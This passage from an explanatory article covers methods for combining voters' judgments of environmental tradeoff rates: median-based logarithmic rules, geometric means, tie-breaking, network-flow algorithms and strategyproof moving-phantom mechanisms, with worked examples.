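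- **The median for two activities.** When there is only one pair, the rule picks the median and nothing else. This rules out squaring the differences, for example. If two voters say 1 bag and the third says 4, the sum of squares is lowest at the average, 2 bags, while the median is 1.

The proof relies mainly on the median condition. Take three values x, y and z in increasing order. If the distance from x to z were not the sum of the distances from x to y and from y to z, Conitzer and colleagues could construct an electorate in which some other value scored at least as well as the median. Distances must therefore add up as they do along a line, and the function g determines each value's position on that line.

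The second theorem adds the condition that the disagreement on any pair must stay the same when the vote and the group value are both multiplied by the same number, as happens when the units change. Only the logarithmic rule satisfies this added condition. On the ruler, the distance from 1 to 2 must equal the distance from 2 to 4 and from 100 to 200. The condition is slightly stronger than requiring that the final result not depend on units. Conitzer and colleagues show that the weaker requirement is enough if g is reasonably smooth, but leave open whether it is enough in general.

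*Deriving weights from pairwise comparison ratio matrices* (1988) had already set out axioms for the distance between sets of ratio judgments and proved that only one measure satisfies them.

The condition on units is hard to object to, because nobody's moral views depend on whether forest is measured in acres or square meters. The median condition is more debatable, because it protects the result against extreme votes but ignores how strongly a minority disagrees. The separate-voters condition is reasonable in a public vote, since it implies equal treatment. The condition that treats all pairs alike has the weakest justification of the four.

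### Whether all pairs should count equally

Treating all pairs alike makes the result depend on which activities are on the list. Suppose the organizers list household trash and office trash separately, and all three voters consider a bag of either equally bad. Every disagreement about trash now counts twice, while the disagreement about gallons per acre still counts once. Closing the gap by changing gallons per acre therefore adds the least to the total disagreement, so the tie disappears and the logarithmic rule gives (150, 2, 300). If the organizers instead list two equivalent kinds of gasoline, the result is (200, 2, 400), and with two equivalent kinds of forest it is (200, 1.5, 300).

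An organizer can therefore choose among the three results by listing one activity twice, even when voters see no difference between the duplicates. Before the vote, organizers should merge activities that people are likely to rate almost identically.

Organizers can also give the pairs different weights. *Aggregating Quantitative Relative Judgments* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach so that each judgment can have its own weight. In the example with two kinds of trash, halving the weight of each comparison with trash would restore the original tie. Organizers might also give more weight to the pairs that matter most for the decision. A city that plans to tax gasoline and trash but has no forest to clear will want the number of bags per gallon to stay as close as possible to what its residents said.

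But weights also give the organizers power over the result. In the three-voter example, weighting one pair at 99 percent of the others is enough to move the whole correction onto it. Equal weights on a carefully edited list are easier to defend.

### Reading the result as an estimate

The logarithmic rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose a true set of tradeoff values exists and each vote is the truth plus a random error. Conitzer and colleagues assume that the errors are independent across voters and pairs, and that the probability of a vote v when the truth is t is proportional to e^(−|g(t) − g(v)|). Multiplying the probabilities of all the votes gives a result proportional to e^(−total score). The maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of values that would make the observed votes most probable, is therefore the set with the lowest total score.

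With logarithms, this means that a vote off by a factor of 4 is half as likely as one off by a factor of 2. (The probabilities have to be measured on a logarithmic scale, because on the ordinary scale they would add up to infinity.) In the example, (150, 2, 300) and the sets that tie with it are 81/36, or 2.25, times as likely to be the truth as any one voter's ballot.

The assumption of independent errors doesn't fit consistent voters. If someone answers two questions and calculates the third answer from them, an error in the first answer also affects the third. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the model can exclude inconsistent ballots and rescale the remaining probabilities. This leaves the logarithmic rule's estimate unchanged, because the probabilities are rescaled by the same factor whatever the true values are.

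How people arrived at their answers matters more. If all three voters thought about gallons per acre and bags per gallon and then multiplied, only those two answers contain independent information. The most likely truth is then the median of each, together with their product, which gives (200, 2, 400). Counting the calculated answers as a third source of evidence produces a tie where there shouldn't be one. Organizers should therefore record which questions each voter answered directly and count only those answers.

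The statistical model also suggests how to set weights. If repeated questions show that errors on one pair are typically twice as large on a log scale as errors on the others, votes on that pair should count half as much. This reasoning applies only to errors, not to real differences in values. If people disagree about forests because some of them care more about wildlife, their votes should not count less just because they vary widely. For pure value judgments, it is doubtful that there is a truth to estimate, so the rule has to be justified by its other properties.

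### Breaking ties

The tie in the example matters in practice because a developer who clears an acre would have to save 150 gallons of gasoline under one of the tied results and 200 under another. The group can also get each of the three main candidates by taking the medians on two pairs and calculating the third. Each candidate comes from choosing one activity as the base and using the votes that compare the others with it.

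| Base activity | Medians the group keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 200 gallons per acre, 300 bags per acre | (200, 1.5, 300) |
| Gasoline | 200 gallons per acre, 2 bags per gallon | (200, 2, 400) |
| Trash | 2 bags per gallon, 300 bags per acre | (150, 2, 300) |

Listing an activity twice has the same effect here as making it the base.

Some organizers may prefer to skip the logarithmic rule and use a base activity from the start. With 20 activities, voters would then answer 19 questions instead of 190, and the results would always be consistent. This is the premise-based procedure, with the comparisons to the base as premises. But the choice of base can change every other value. The procedure works best when one activity is clearly the easiest to compare with the others and the organizers choose it as the base for that reason.

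If no activity stands out, dividing the gap equally is the fairest way to break the tie. In the example, this means lowering the first two medians and raising the third by the same factor, the cube root of 4/3 or about 1.10. In general, the group can choose the tied set with the smallest sum of squared logarithmic distances to the pairwise medians. The result does not depend on units or on the direction of the questions. Measuring distances to the medians instead of the individual votes also prevents one extreme vote from pulling the tie-break toward it.

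Leaving the software to break the tie would be a mistake. It usually reports one of the tied solutions without indicating that there are others, and which one it reports may depend on the order in which someone entered the activities.

A tie also lets very few votes decide the result. If 1,000 people held each of the three opinions, one additional voter who submitted (200, 2, 400) would make those values the only winner. With the equal division, the same vote would move the result from 181.7 gallons per acre to 200. Organizers should therefore publish the range of nearly tied results along with the winner.

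### The geometric mean

Another way to get a consistent result is to average the votes. The ordinary average doesn't work, because it gives 200, 2 and about 367 in the example, and 200 × 2 is 400. The geometric mean does. To find it for three voters, the group multiplies their values and takes the cube root:

- Gallons per acre: ∛(100 × 300 × 200) ≈ 181.7
- Bags per gallon: ∛(2 × 1 × 3) ≈ 1.82
- Bags per acre: ∛(200 × 300 × 600) ≈ 330.2

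These values are consistent without correction. Each voter's third number is the product of the first two, and multiplying the voters' answers to each question and taking the cube root preserves that relationship. *A quantitative discursive dilemma* (Claussen and Røisland, 2007) shows that whether a group can combine judgments one question at a time depends on the formula that links the questions. The geometric mean suits tradeoff values because they are linked by multiplication.

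The result matches the equal division of the logarithmic rule's tie only because of these particular numbers. Medians and geometric means are often close, however. In a large group, they are nearly equal if opinions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, with as many people at twice the typical value as at half of it. The medians are then nearly consistent too.

In the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method developed by Thomas Saaty, people compare options in pairs and a formula turns the comparisons into weights. The standard way to combine different people's comparisons is the geometric mean. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) explains that this is the natural choice because, within a broad class of averages, only the geometric mean gives matching results when everyone compares the same two options in reverse order and doubles when everyone's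 answer doubles.

If voters are inconsistent, their geometric means may be too, and the analyst then needs another step. For each activity, the analyst multiplies its rates against all activities, including a rate of 1 against itself, and takes the n-th root, where n is the number of activities. Suppose a voter says 150 gallons per acre, 2 bags per gallon and 500 bags per acre. Forest gets ∛(1 × 150 × 500) ≈ 42.2, gasoline gets ∛(1/150 × 1 × 2) ≈ 0.237, and trash gets ∛(1/500 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.1. The ratios of these weights give consistent rates of 178 gallons per acre, 2.37 bags per gallon and 422 bags per acre. This procedure, called the row geometric mean, minimizes the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the original and consistent rates, so it is the logarithmic rule with squares in place of absolute values.

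The analytic hierarchy process usually uses a different formula for this step, the eigenvector method, which is a poor choice for tradeoff values. With four or more activities and inconsistent answers, its result can depend on whether people say how much better one option is or how much worse the other is. In one of Bozóki and Csató's examples, an option has a weight of 18.4 and its rival 22.7 when the question is asked one way, but 20.1 and 19.3 when it is asked the other way. They also describe a case where two people's answers each put the same option first, but their combined answers put another first. The row geometric mean avoids both problems.

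### Extreme votes

The geometric mean's main weakness is that every vote moves it, and extreme votes move it most. Suppose voter 3 multiplies both trash rates by 100 and submits (200, 300, 60,000). The geometric means of bags per gallon and bags per acre both rise by a factor of ∛100, or about 4.6, the first from 1.82 to 8.43 and the second from 330 to 1,533. The medians and the results of the logarithmic rule don't change, because voter 3 was already above the middle on both pairs. Voters can still have reasons to misreport under the logarithmic rule, but they can't gain without limit by submitting more extreme numbers.

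In a large electorate, one person has little effect on either method. If one voter in 1,000 exaggerates a hundredfold, the geometric mean changes by about 0.5 percent. If 100 of the 1,000 organize to do the same, the geometric mean rises by 58 percent, while the median of a single pair can rise no further than the 60th percentile of the honest votes.

*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an organizer could manipulate the result by adding experts. Six experts compare four options, and the geometric mean of their judgments gives the first option 1.20 times the weight of the second. The organizer then adds two experts who have agreed to promote the second option, and the ratio falls to 0.80, putting the second option ahead. The median of the direct comparisons between these two options would have fallen only from about 1.22 to 1.10,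 so the first would have stayed ahead.

Kułakowski and colleagues propose giving less weight to experts whose judgments are far from the group's or unusually inconsistent. This may be reasonable for engineers estimating the strength of a bridge, but in a vote on values it would penalize minorities for disagreeing and people who find the questions hard. Dishonest voters could also avoid detection by keeping their exaggerations moderate and consistent. Using absolute differences limits the influence of extreme votes without anyone deciding who is dishonest. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) mentions a related method in which a single outlier can't prevent the group from finding the correct weights.

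The geometric mean also fails when a voter refuses to trade. If one voter answers that no amount of gasoline is as bad as clearing an acre, the group's value is infinite. If one voter considers gasoline harmless, that voter's number of bags per gallon is zero, and so is the group's. The logarithmic rule can treat "no amount" as any number far above the other votes, and the exact number makes no difference as long as the group's value stays below it.

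A less obvious drawback is that a voter can change the geometric mean by agreeing with it. If voter 3 accepts the result and submits it as their new ballot, the number of bags per gallon falls from 1.82 to 1.54. One of Dietrich and List's six requirements rules out this effect. The effect matters for anyone hoping that voters will move toward a consensus over several rounds, because each concession would change the result they are moving toward.

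The choice between absolute and squared differences matters less if the goal is accuracy and nobody is trying to influence the result. Xu and colleagues tested both on sports and programming contests, including 878 Formula 1 races, 80 chess tournaments, 44 marathons and 327 online programming contests. They treated each contest as a judgment about how much better one contestant is than another, and used earlier contests to predict later ones. Both versions were always among the best methods for predicting who would finish ahead and by how much. Taking each contestant's average or median score was less reliable, partly because some people compete only in easy races.

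That last finding is relevant to ballots on which people answer only some of the questions. If the voters who compare forest with gasoline are unusually worried about forests, the median for that pair can mislead, just as a marathon runner's average from easy courses can. A method that fits all the comparisons together can use the other pairs as a check. But the tests are weak evidence about which version is better for contested values, because contestants have a real level of ability for the predictions to approach, and nobody exaggerates race results to influence a policy.

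### Choosing a rule

Organizers should start by calculating the pairwise medians and checking how far they are from being consistent. If the gaps are only a few percent, almost any sensible rule will give nearly the same values, so organizers can choose the one that is easiest to explain. If the gaps are large, organizers should find out which groups of voters hold the median view on each pair. A large gap usually means that the public is divided into blocs, which officials should know before they adopt any number.

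For a small panel of experts who have no stake in the result, the geometric mean is a good choice because it gives one answer that anyone with a calculator can check. For a public vote that will influence taxes or permits, the logarithmic rule is better because it limits the effect of extreme votes and still works when some voters refuse to trade. Any tie under this rule should be divided equally. The linear rule has no advantage that makes up for its dependence on units.

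Whichever rule the organizers choose, they should announce it before the vote, together with the list of activities, any weights and the tie-break. After the vote, they should check whether tied or nearly tied results lead to different decisions. For example, replacing the old car was worthwhile above 0.83 bags per gallon, and every result for the three voters is well above that. If the new car added twice as much waste, the threshold would be 1.67. The replacement would then be worthwhile at 1.82 or 2 bags per gallon but not at 1.5, so the decision would depend on the tie-break.

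## Computing the result for many activities and voters

A group can apply the logarithmic rule by hand to three activities, but with 20 it has to make 190 tradeoff values consistent. Giving each activity its own score makes the calculation manageable.

### One score per activity

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the condition t(a,b) × t(b,c) = t(a,c) becomes ln t(a,b) + ln t(b,c) = ln t(a,c). Differences between scores always add up in the same way. If q(a) is the score of activity a, then [q(a) − q(b)] + [q(b) − q(c)] = q(a) − q(c). The group can therefore make the values consistent by setting ln t(a,b) = q(a) − q(b) for every pair.

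For example, suppose trash has a score of 0, gasoline 0.69 and forest 5.70. Forest is 5.01 above gasoline, and e^5.01 is about 150, so clearing an acre is as bad as using 150 gallons. Similarly, a gallon is as bad as 2 bags of trash, and an acre is as bad as 300. These values, (150, 2, 300), are one of the tied results for the three voters who compared forest, gasoline and trash. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the tradeoff values, so one activity can have a score of 0. With 20 activities, the computer then has to find 19 scores.

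### The linear program

Conitzer and colleagues find the best scores with a linear program, which is a problem of minimizing a sum when the unknowns have to satisfy a list of simple inequalities. Let v(i,a,b) be the logarithm of voter i's value for activities a and b. The program is:

minimize Σ d(i,a,b)

subject to

d(i,a,b) ≥ q(a) − q(b) − v(i,a,b)

d(i,a,b) ≥ v(i,a,b) − q(a) + q(b)

The unknowns are the scores q and the distances d. The top line adds up the distances between the votes and the group's values, over all voters and pairs. A linear program can't contain an absolute value, so each vote has two inequalities that set a minimum for its d. If the group's value is above the vote, the first inequality has a positive right-hand side and the second a negative one. If it is below, the signs are reversed. Because the program minimizes the sum, each d falls until it equals the positive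 side, which is the absolute difference.

Voter 1 said 100 gallons per acre. If the scores imply 150, the inequalities require d ≥ 0.41 and d ≥ −0.41, so d is 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5. If some votes have more weight than others, the top line multiplies each distance by the vote's weight. The last step converts the score differences back into tradeoff values.

General-purpose software solves small programs of this kind quickly, but the programs grow with the number of votes. If 1,000 voters each compare all 190 pairs, the program has 190,000 distances and 380,000 inequalities.

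### Hill-climbing

Conitzer and colleagues also describe a simpler method, hill-climbing. It starts with any scores and adjusts them one activity at a time, moving each score to the position that minimizes the total distance while the others stay fixed. It stops when no single move reduces that distance.

The best position for forest is a median of the implied votes on it. Suppose a gallon is as bad as 2 bags under the current scores. The three votes of 100, 300 and 200 gallons per acre then imply that an acre is as bad as 200, 600 and 400 bags. The direct votes on bags per acre are 200, 300 and 600. These six numbers are the implied votes on forest, and any value from 300 to 400 bags is a median. Here a single move reaches the optimum, and 300 and 400 are two of the tied results.

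In tests with up to 20 activities or 100 voters, Conitzer and colleagues could not distinguish hill-climbing's results from the optimum, and hill-climbing ran much faster than the linear program. But it can stop before reaching the optimum. *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gives an example with six activities and one voter who compares every pair. Scores count doublings, so a difference of 1 means one activity is twice as bad as the other. The voter considers activity 1 twice as bad as activity 4, 2 twice as bad as 5, and 3 twice as bad as 6, but considers the activities in every other pair equally bad.

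The optimum gives all six activities the same score. It is off by 1 on each of the three unequal pairs, for a loss (the total distance) of 3. If hill-climbing starts with activities 1, 2 and 3 at a score of 1 and the others at 0, the scores fit the three unequal pairs but are off by 1 on six others, such as 1 and 5, so the loss is 6. The implied votes on activity 1 are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their median is 1, so activity 1 keeps its score, as does every other activity. Lowering the scores of activities 1, 2 and 3 together would reduce the loss, but hill-climbing changes only one score at a time. It would therefore stop with three of the activities rated twice as bad as the other three.

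Even when hill-climbing can escape, it may be very slow. If the voter instead puts activity 1 above activity 2 by 0.001, each round of three moves lowers the three high scores by 0.001, so reaching the bottom takes about 3,000 moves.

To see how much this matters on larger ballots, Zhang and colleagues generated random comparisons among 100 activities and averaged ten runs. Hill-climbing's loss was 2.04 times the optimal loss with 100 comparisons, 1.20 times with 200, 1.06 times with 300 and 1.02 times with 500. The first ratio overstates the problem. Scores can match most of 100 such comparisons exactly, so the optimal loss is small and a modest excess doubles it. When voters compared every pair, hill-climbing usually matched the optimum.

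### The link to network flows

Zhang and colleagues found a faster exact method by showing that the problem is equivalent to a network flow problem. They illustrate this with three voters who compare gasoline, trash and deforestation. The table gives their votes in doublings, so 3 means eight times as bad and −1 means half as bad. One optimal set of scores is 0 for gasoline, 1 for trash and −1 for deforestation, and other sets tie with it.

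| Pair | Voter | Vote | Score difference | Distance | Flow | Flow × vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gasoline, trash | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| gasoline, trash | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| gasoline, trash | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| gasoline, deforestation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| gasoline, deforestation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| gasoline, deforestation | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
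| trash, deforestation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| trash, deforestation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| trash, deforestation | 3 | −2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 12 | | 12 |

The distances add up to 12, and no scores can do better. On gasoline and trash, voters 2 and 3 are 2 apart, so the distances from any group value to their two votes add up to at least 2. Likewise, voters 1 and 2 are 2 apart on gasoline and deforestation, and voters 2 and 3 are 4 apart on trash and deforestation. In the three remaining votes, voter 1 puts gasoline 1 above trash and trash 2 above deforestation, which implies that gasoline is 3 above deforestation. Voter 3 puts gasoline 1 below deforestation, so these votes conflict by 4. The four conflicts share no votes, so every set of scores has a loss of at least 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12.

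The flow column contains the same proof. Each activity acts as a junction and each vote as a pipe that can carry flow in either direction, up to the vote's weight, which is 1 here. Each unit of flow from the first activity in the pair to the second adds the vote's value to the flow's total, and each unit in the other direction subtracts it. A circulation is a flow in which as much leaves each junction as enters it, so it consists of loops like the four conflicts. The maximum-cost circulation problem is to find the circulation with the largest total.

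No circulation can earn more than the loss of any set of scores. Score differences cancel out around a loop, so the sum of the votes around it can't exceed the total distance between those votes and the score differences. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best circulation earns exactly the smallest possible loss. Once software has found this circulation, its flows can be used to find the scores. If a pipe is not full in either direction, the score difference must equal its vote. If it is full in the forward direction, the difference can be at most the vote, and if it is full in the backward direction, it must be at least the vote. A shortest-path calculation, like those used for route planning, finds scores that satisfy all these conditions.

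On a laptop, general-purpose linear programming software almost never finished the largest test cases, while the flow method was fast on every kind of ballot. Hill-climbing was faster on some ballots but slower when the votes were scattered around an underlying true value.

### How fast the calculation can be

The equivalence also limits how much the method can improve without better flow algorithms. Zhang and colleagues show how to turn a flow problem with n junctions and m one-way pipes into a tradeoff problem with n + 1 activities and 3m votes. Solving the tradeoff problem and a simpler problem, finding the largest possible flow, solves the original. A much faster way to compute tradeoff values would therefore either speed up minimum-cost flow (the same problem with the signs reversed) or show that it is no harder than the simpler flow problem. Either result would have been a breakthrough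 in a field researchers had worked on since the 1950s.

In 2019, the best guaranteed running time for voters with different weights grew roughly as m^1.5, where m is the number of votes, so ten times as many votes meant about 32 times as much work. Chen, Kyng and colleagues improved on this in 2022 by solving minimum-cost flow in almost linear time. For large enough inputs, ten times the input now takes only a little more than ten times the work.

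Xu and colleagues used this result to show that computing scores with the logarithmic rule also takes almost linear time, with negligible error. The same is true of every rule that raises each distance to a power p of at least 1 and adds up the results. The logarithmic rule has p = 1, and p = 2 squares the distances.

Xu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for p below 1, even if the answer only has to be very close to the optimum. Suppose p is 0.5 and two votes on a pair are 0 and 1. A group value of 0 or 1 has a loss of 1, but a value halfway between has a loss of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower when the group value matches one of the votes, and with many activities there are a huge number of ways to choose which vote to match on each pair. Xu and colleagues show that finding the best combination is as hard as dividing the points of a network into two groups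 with as many links as possible between them, a well-known NP-hard problem. Such rules might appeal to organizers who want to discount extreme votes heavily, but they are impractical on large ballots.

Almost linear time is so far mostly theoretical. Xu and colleagues call the general method "galactic", meaning its advantage appears only on inputs far larger than any real one, and they tested only p = 1 and p = 2. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) has since simplified the method, but its bound still multiplies the size of the input by a factor in the tens of trillions for a million votes, if the unstated constant in the formula is 1. *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak, 2026) takes a different approach whose running time grows roughly with the square of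 the number of junctions, which is almost the best possible when nearly every pair of junctions has a link.

Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) present the first practical version of the 2022 method in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*. They compared it with solvers from LEMON, the software library that Zhang and colleagues had used. On one of 12 families of test problems, its running time grew as m^1.04, versus m^1.48 for LEMON. It also scaled slightly better on another family and about as well on five. But it is usually slower at practical sizes, and in two cases it returned a flow that was not optimal, so the older software is still the better choice for an official vote.

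Speed matters little for a ballot with 20 activities, but it matters more when the "activities" are combinations of features. Zhang and colleagues mention kidney exchanges, where people may judge how much priority to give a young patient who drinks little and has skin cancer in remission. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 types of patient and more than 500,000 pairs of types. With enough features, even listing the types becomes impossible, and organizers would do better to have people judge the features separately.

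### Tests on race results

Xu and colleagues ran tests on past contests, counting a race that Alice finishes ten minutes ahead of Bob as a vote that Alice is ten minutes better. The program gives each contestant one score, using plain differences instead of logarithms, and they then check how well the scores predict the next race.

One of their examples shows why this can work better than averaging. Bob ran marathons in Boston, New York and Chicago in 4:11, 4:18 and 4:01, an average of 4:10. Charlie ran only Chicago, the easiest of the three, in 4:09. The averages put Charlie ahead by a minute, although Bob beat him by eight minutes in the only race they both ran. Scores fitted to the differences put Bob ahead.

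The table shows how often, in percent, each method correctly predicted which of two contestants would do better. Guessing would get 50.

| Method | Chess | Formula 1 | Marathons | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, absolute distances (p = 1) | 68.4 | 66.5 | 79.6 | 65.3 |
| Scores, squared distances (p = 2) | 66.8 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 65.6 |
| Median past result | 64.1 | 54.1 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
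| Average past result | 62.5 | 55.1 | 78.8 | 64.3 |
| Borda | 62.9 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| Kemeny-Young | 55.6 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| Matrix factorization | 66.6 | 64.6 | 79.4 | 65.8 |

Borda gives contestants points for their rank in each contest, and Kemeny-Young searches for the ranking that contradicts past rankings least often. Matrix factorization, which is common in recommendation systems, estimates hidden factors for each contestant and contest. It did about as well as the scores, but its factors are harder to interpret.

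The methods were much worse at predicting margins. In chess, the error with absolute distances was 98 percent of the error from always predicting a tie, and in Formula 1 it was 97 percent. In Formula 1, using the average past result gave eight times the error of predicting a tie, presumably because some races take much longer than others. This matters for tradeoff values, which express how much worse one activity is than another, because a method can order activities fairly well and still estimate those margins poorly.

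Absolute distances predicted better than squared distances when the data included extreme results. When Xu and colleagues added Formula 1 drivers who had not finished, with a penalty of 1,000 seconds for each missing lap, absolute distances predicted 62.4 percent of pairs correctly and squared distances 57.3 percent. In tournaments of a crossword-style word game, however, the median past result was slightly more accurate than absolute distances, at 77.3 percent compared with 76.3 percent.

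These tests are good evidence that one score per activity can usefully summarize incomplete and noisy comparisons, but they don't show that the result is fair to voters with unusual opinions. In presenting the work, Xu and colleagues note that people who study voting want transparent, simple rules that discourage strategic voting, while people who study ranking want good predictions. Organizers of a real ballot could run a similar test by hiding a tenth of the answers and predicting them from the rest. This would measure how well the scores describe the voters' opinions, but not whether those opinions are right.

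### Checks before publishing the values

The comparisons must link all the activities, directly or through others. If voters compare forest only with gasoline, and trash only with plastic, their answers can't determine the rate between gasoline and trash. The software will still report a rate, but it may only reflect the starting scores. Activities can easily be left unlinked on a long list. If organizers draw 100 comparisons at random among 100 activities, about 13 activities will typically not appear in any of them. A single link is also too few, because if just one vote connects two groups of activities, the program matches it exactly and one person sets every rate between the groups.

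Organizers also need to justify the weights, even if they are equal. With equal weights, the program counts every comparison equally, so a voter who compares all 190 pairs has 19 times the influence of one who compares 10. Dividing each voter's weight by the number of pairs they compared gives everyone the same total weight.

An approximate answer may lack legitimacy even if it is close. Zhang and colleagues warn that it can lose the properties that justified the rule. With hill-climbing, whoever picks the starting scores may also determine the result, as in the six-activity example. Xu and colleagues lost little accuracy when they sampled only 40 percent of the chess comparisons, but voters would object if organizers ignored 60 percent of their answers. Approximations are fine for drafts, but organizers should compute the official result with an exact method and publish the flows with the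 scores, so that anyone can confirm that the two totals match.

Finally, organizers should publish the pairs with the largest remaining disagreement and show how much of it comes from the voters and how much from making the values consistent. In the example with gasoline, trash and deforestation, the total distance is 4 on every pair. On the two pairs with deforestation, the group's value is the median, so all of the distance comes from the voters' disagreement. On gasoline and trash, the median would have a distance of 2, so the other 2 comes from making the values consistent. The scores make a gallon of gasoline half as bad as a bag of trash, although two of the three voters consider it twice as bad. If the gap is divided equally among the pairs, as with other ties, gasoline becomes about 1.26 times as bad as trash, which is easier to defend to those two voters.

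## Keeping participants from gaining by exaggeration

Voters who know how the organizers will combine the answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their values. Suppose three voters think a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 2, 4 and 10 bags of trash. If the group uses the mean, honest votes give about 5.3 bags. The third voter can raise that to 10 by reporting 24, because (2 + 4 + 24) / 3 = 10. If the group uses the median, the result is 4 whether the third voter reports 10, 24 or a million.

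The other voters can exaggerate too, and then the mean depends heavily on the ballot's limits. Suppose the ballot accepts anything from 0 to 30. If the first two voters report 0 and the third reports 30, the mean is 10, and none of them can do better by changing their report. If the ballot stops at 12, the third voter reports 12 instead and the mean is 4. Whoever sets the upper limit can therefore choose between the second voter's ideal value, 4, and the third's, 10.

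### Why the median is strategyproof

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one ideal value and likes a result less the further it is from that value on either side.

A voter whose ideal is above the median can't gain by misreporting it. Any report at or above the median leaves the result unchanged, and a report below it can only move the result down, away from the voter's ideal. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a voter whose ideal is below the median. A voter whose ideal is the median already gets the result they want.

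Groups can't gain either, as Conitzer and colleagues note. To raise the median, a group needs a member whose ideal is at or below the median to report a value above it, and that member ends up worse off. The median also beats every other value in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example, two of the three voters prefer 4 to anything higher, and two prefer it to anything lower.

The units don't matter, because a voter with single-peaked preferences over bags per gallon also has them over gallons per bag. But some people's preferences have two peaks. Suppose the third voter most wants a value of 10, because it would lead to a gasoline tax high enough to change how people drive, but prefers 2 to 4, because a moderate tax would cost money without changing how they drive. Reporting 2 instead of 10 moves the median from 4 to 2, so this voter gains by lying.

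### Moulin's phantoms

With an even number of voters, the usual practice of averaging the two middle votes is not strategyproof. If one voter wants 2 and another wants 4, the average is 3, but the second voter can get 4 by reporting 6. The organizers can prevent this by adding a fixed vote, say 3, and taking the median of the three votes.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed how far this idea extends. Adding fixed votes, called phantoms, keeps the median strategyproof because they act like the votes of people who never change their minds. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2021) states the result for rules that treat voters equally and whose results change gradually as the votes change. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of the n votes and n + 1 phantoms. The condition for never choosing a dominated result is that one phantom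 is at the lowest possible value and another at the highest. These two cancel out, leaving n − 1.

Three voters therefore leave room for two phantoms, and the organizers' choice of where to put them can change the result completely.

| Position of the two phantoms | Result for votes of 2, 4 and 10 | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| one at the bottom, one at the top | 4 | ordinary median |
| both at the bottom | 2 | the lowest vote wins |
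| both at the top | 10 | the highest vote wins |
| both at 3 | 3 | 3 wins unless all voters are on the same side of it |

The rule in the last row could suit a government that wants to change an official value only when everyone agrees on the direction. Placing fewer phantoms at the official value would let a large majority change it.

The phantoms can also be evenly spaced. On the ballot from 0 to 30, the four phantoms would be at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the median of these and the three votes is 10. The mean gave the same value after everyone exaggerated, but now the voters can get it by voting honestly. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, even spacing keeps the result closer to the mean than any other placement does.

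### Dividing a fixed number of points

Setting several values at once is harder, because they have to fit together. In the simplest case, voters divide 100 points among attributes, and the only requirement is that the result also adds up to 100. Suppose three voters divide their points as follows.

| | Warming | Energy dependence | Land use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
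| Voter 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Medians | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Welfare-maximizing rule | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Independent markets | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The medians add up to 120 and must be brought down to 100. Freeman and colleagues show that scaling the results of a closely related rule gives voters a reason to lie, and propose moving the phantoms instead. All phantoms start at 0 and rise on a schedule that is fixed in advance and is the same for every attribute, until the medians of votes and phantoms add up to 100.

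In the independent markets mechanism, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. With three voters, they are at 0, t, 2t and 3t. When t is 20, the medians in the example are 40, 20 and 20, which add up to 80 instead of the required 100. When t is 25, the phantoms are at 0, 25, 50 and 75, and the medians are 50, 25 and 25, which add up to 100.

The name comes from a market that produces the same numbers. For each attribute, an imaginary seller offers four units of a good. Every voter has a dollar to spend in each market and is willing to pay up to their own share for a unit, so 80 points means 80 cents. In the warming market, voters 1 and 2 each buy two units at 50 cents. In each of the other markets, voter 3 buys all four units at 25 cents. The three prices add up to a dollar. (The number of units is 100/t, so it changes with the votes.)

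Every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof if voters judge a result by adding up the differences between its points and their own. In the first step of the proof, the phantoms stay still, so a lie can only push each number away from the liar's ideal or leave it unchanged, as with a single median. In the second step, the phantoms move until the total is 100 again, which moves all the numbers in the same direction. This may help the liar, but the total movement equals the amount by which the lie changed the total, which can't exceed the harm done in the first step.

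The welfare-maximizing rule chooses the division with the smallest total distance to the votes. If several divisions tie, it picks the one closest to an equal split. Freeman and colleagues credit two earlier groups with showing that the rule is strategyproof, and prove that it is a moving-phantom rule in which the phantoms rise one after another.

#### Proportionality and efficiency

In the example, the welfare-maximizing rule gives warming 60 points and independent markets gives it 50, so voter 3 does better under independent markets. The difference can be much larger. If 100 voters put all their points on warming and 99 put all theirs on land use, the welfare-maximizing rule gives warming all the points. Independent markets divides the points in the ratio 100 to 99, which is what Freeman and colleagues mean by proportional.

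A proportional rule can produce a dominated result. Suppose only two people vote, one for (80, 20, 0) and the other for (80, 0, 20). Independent markets gives (60, 20, 20), even though both voters want 80 points for warming and would prefer (80, 10, 10). Freeman and colleagues prove that the welfare-maximizing rule is the only moving-phantom rule that always avoids dominated results, however many attributes the ballot lists.

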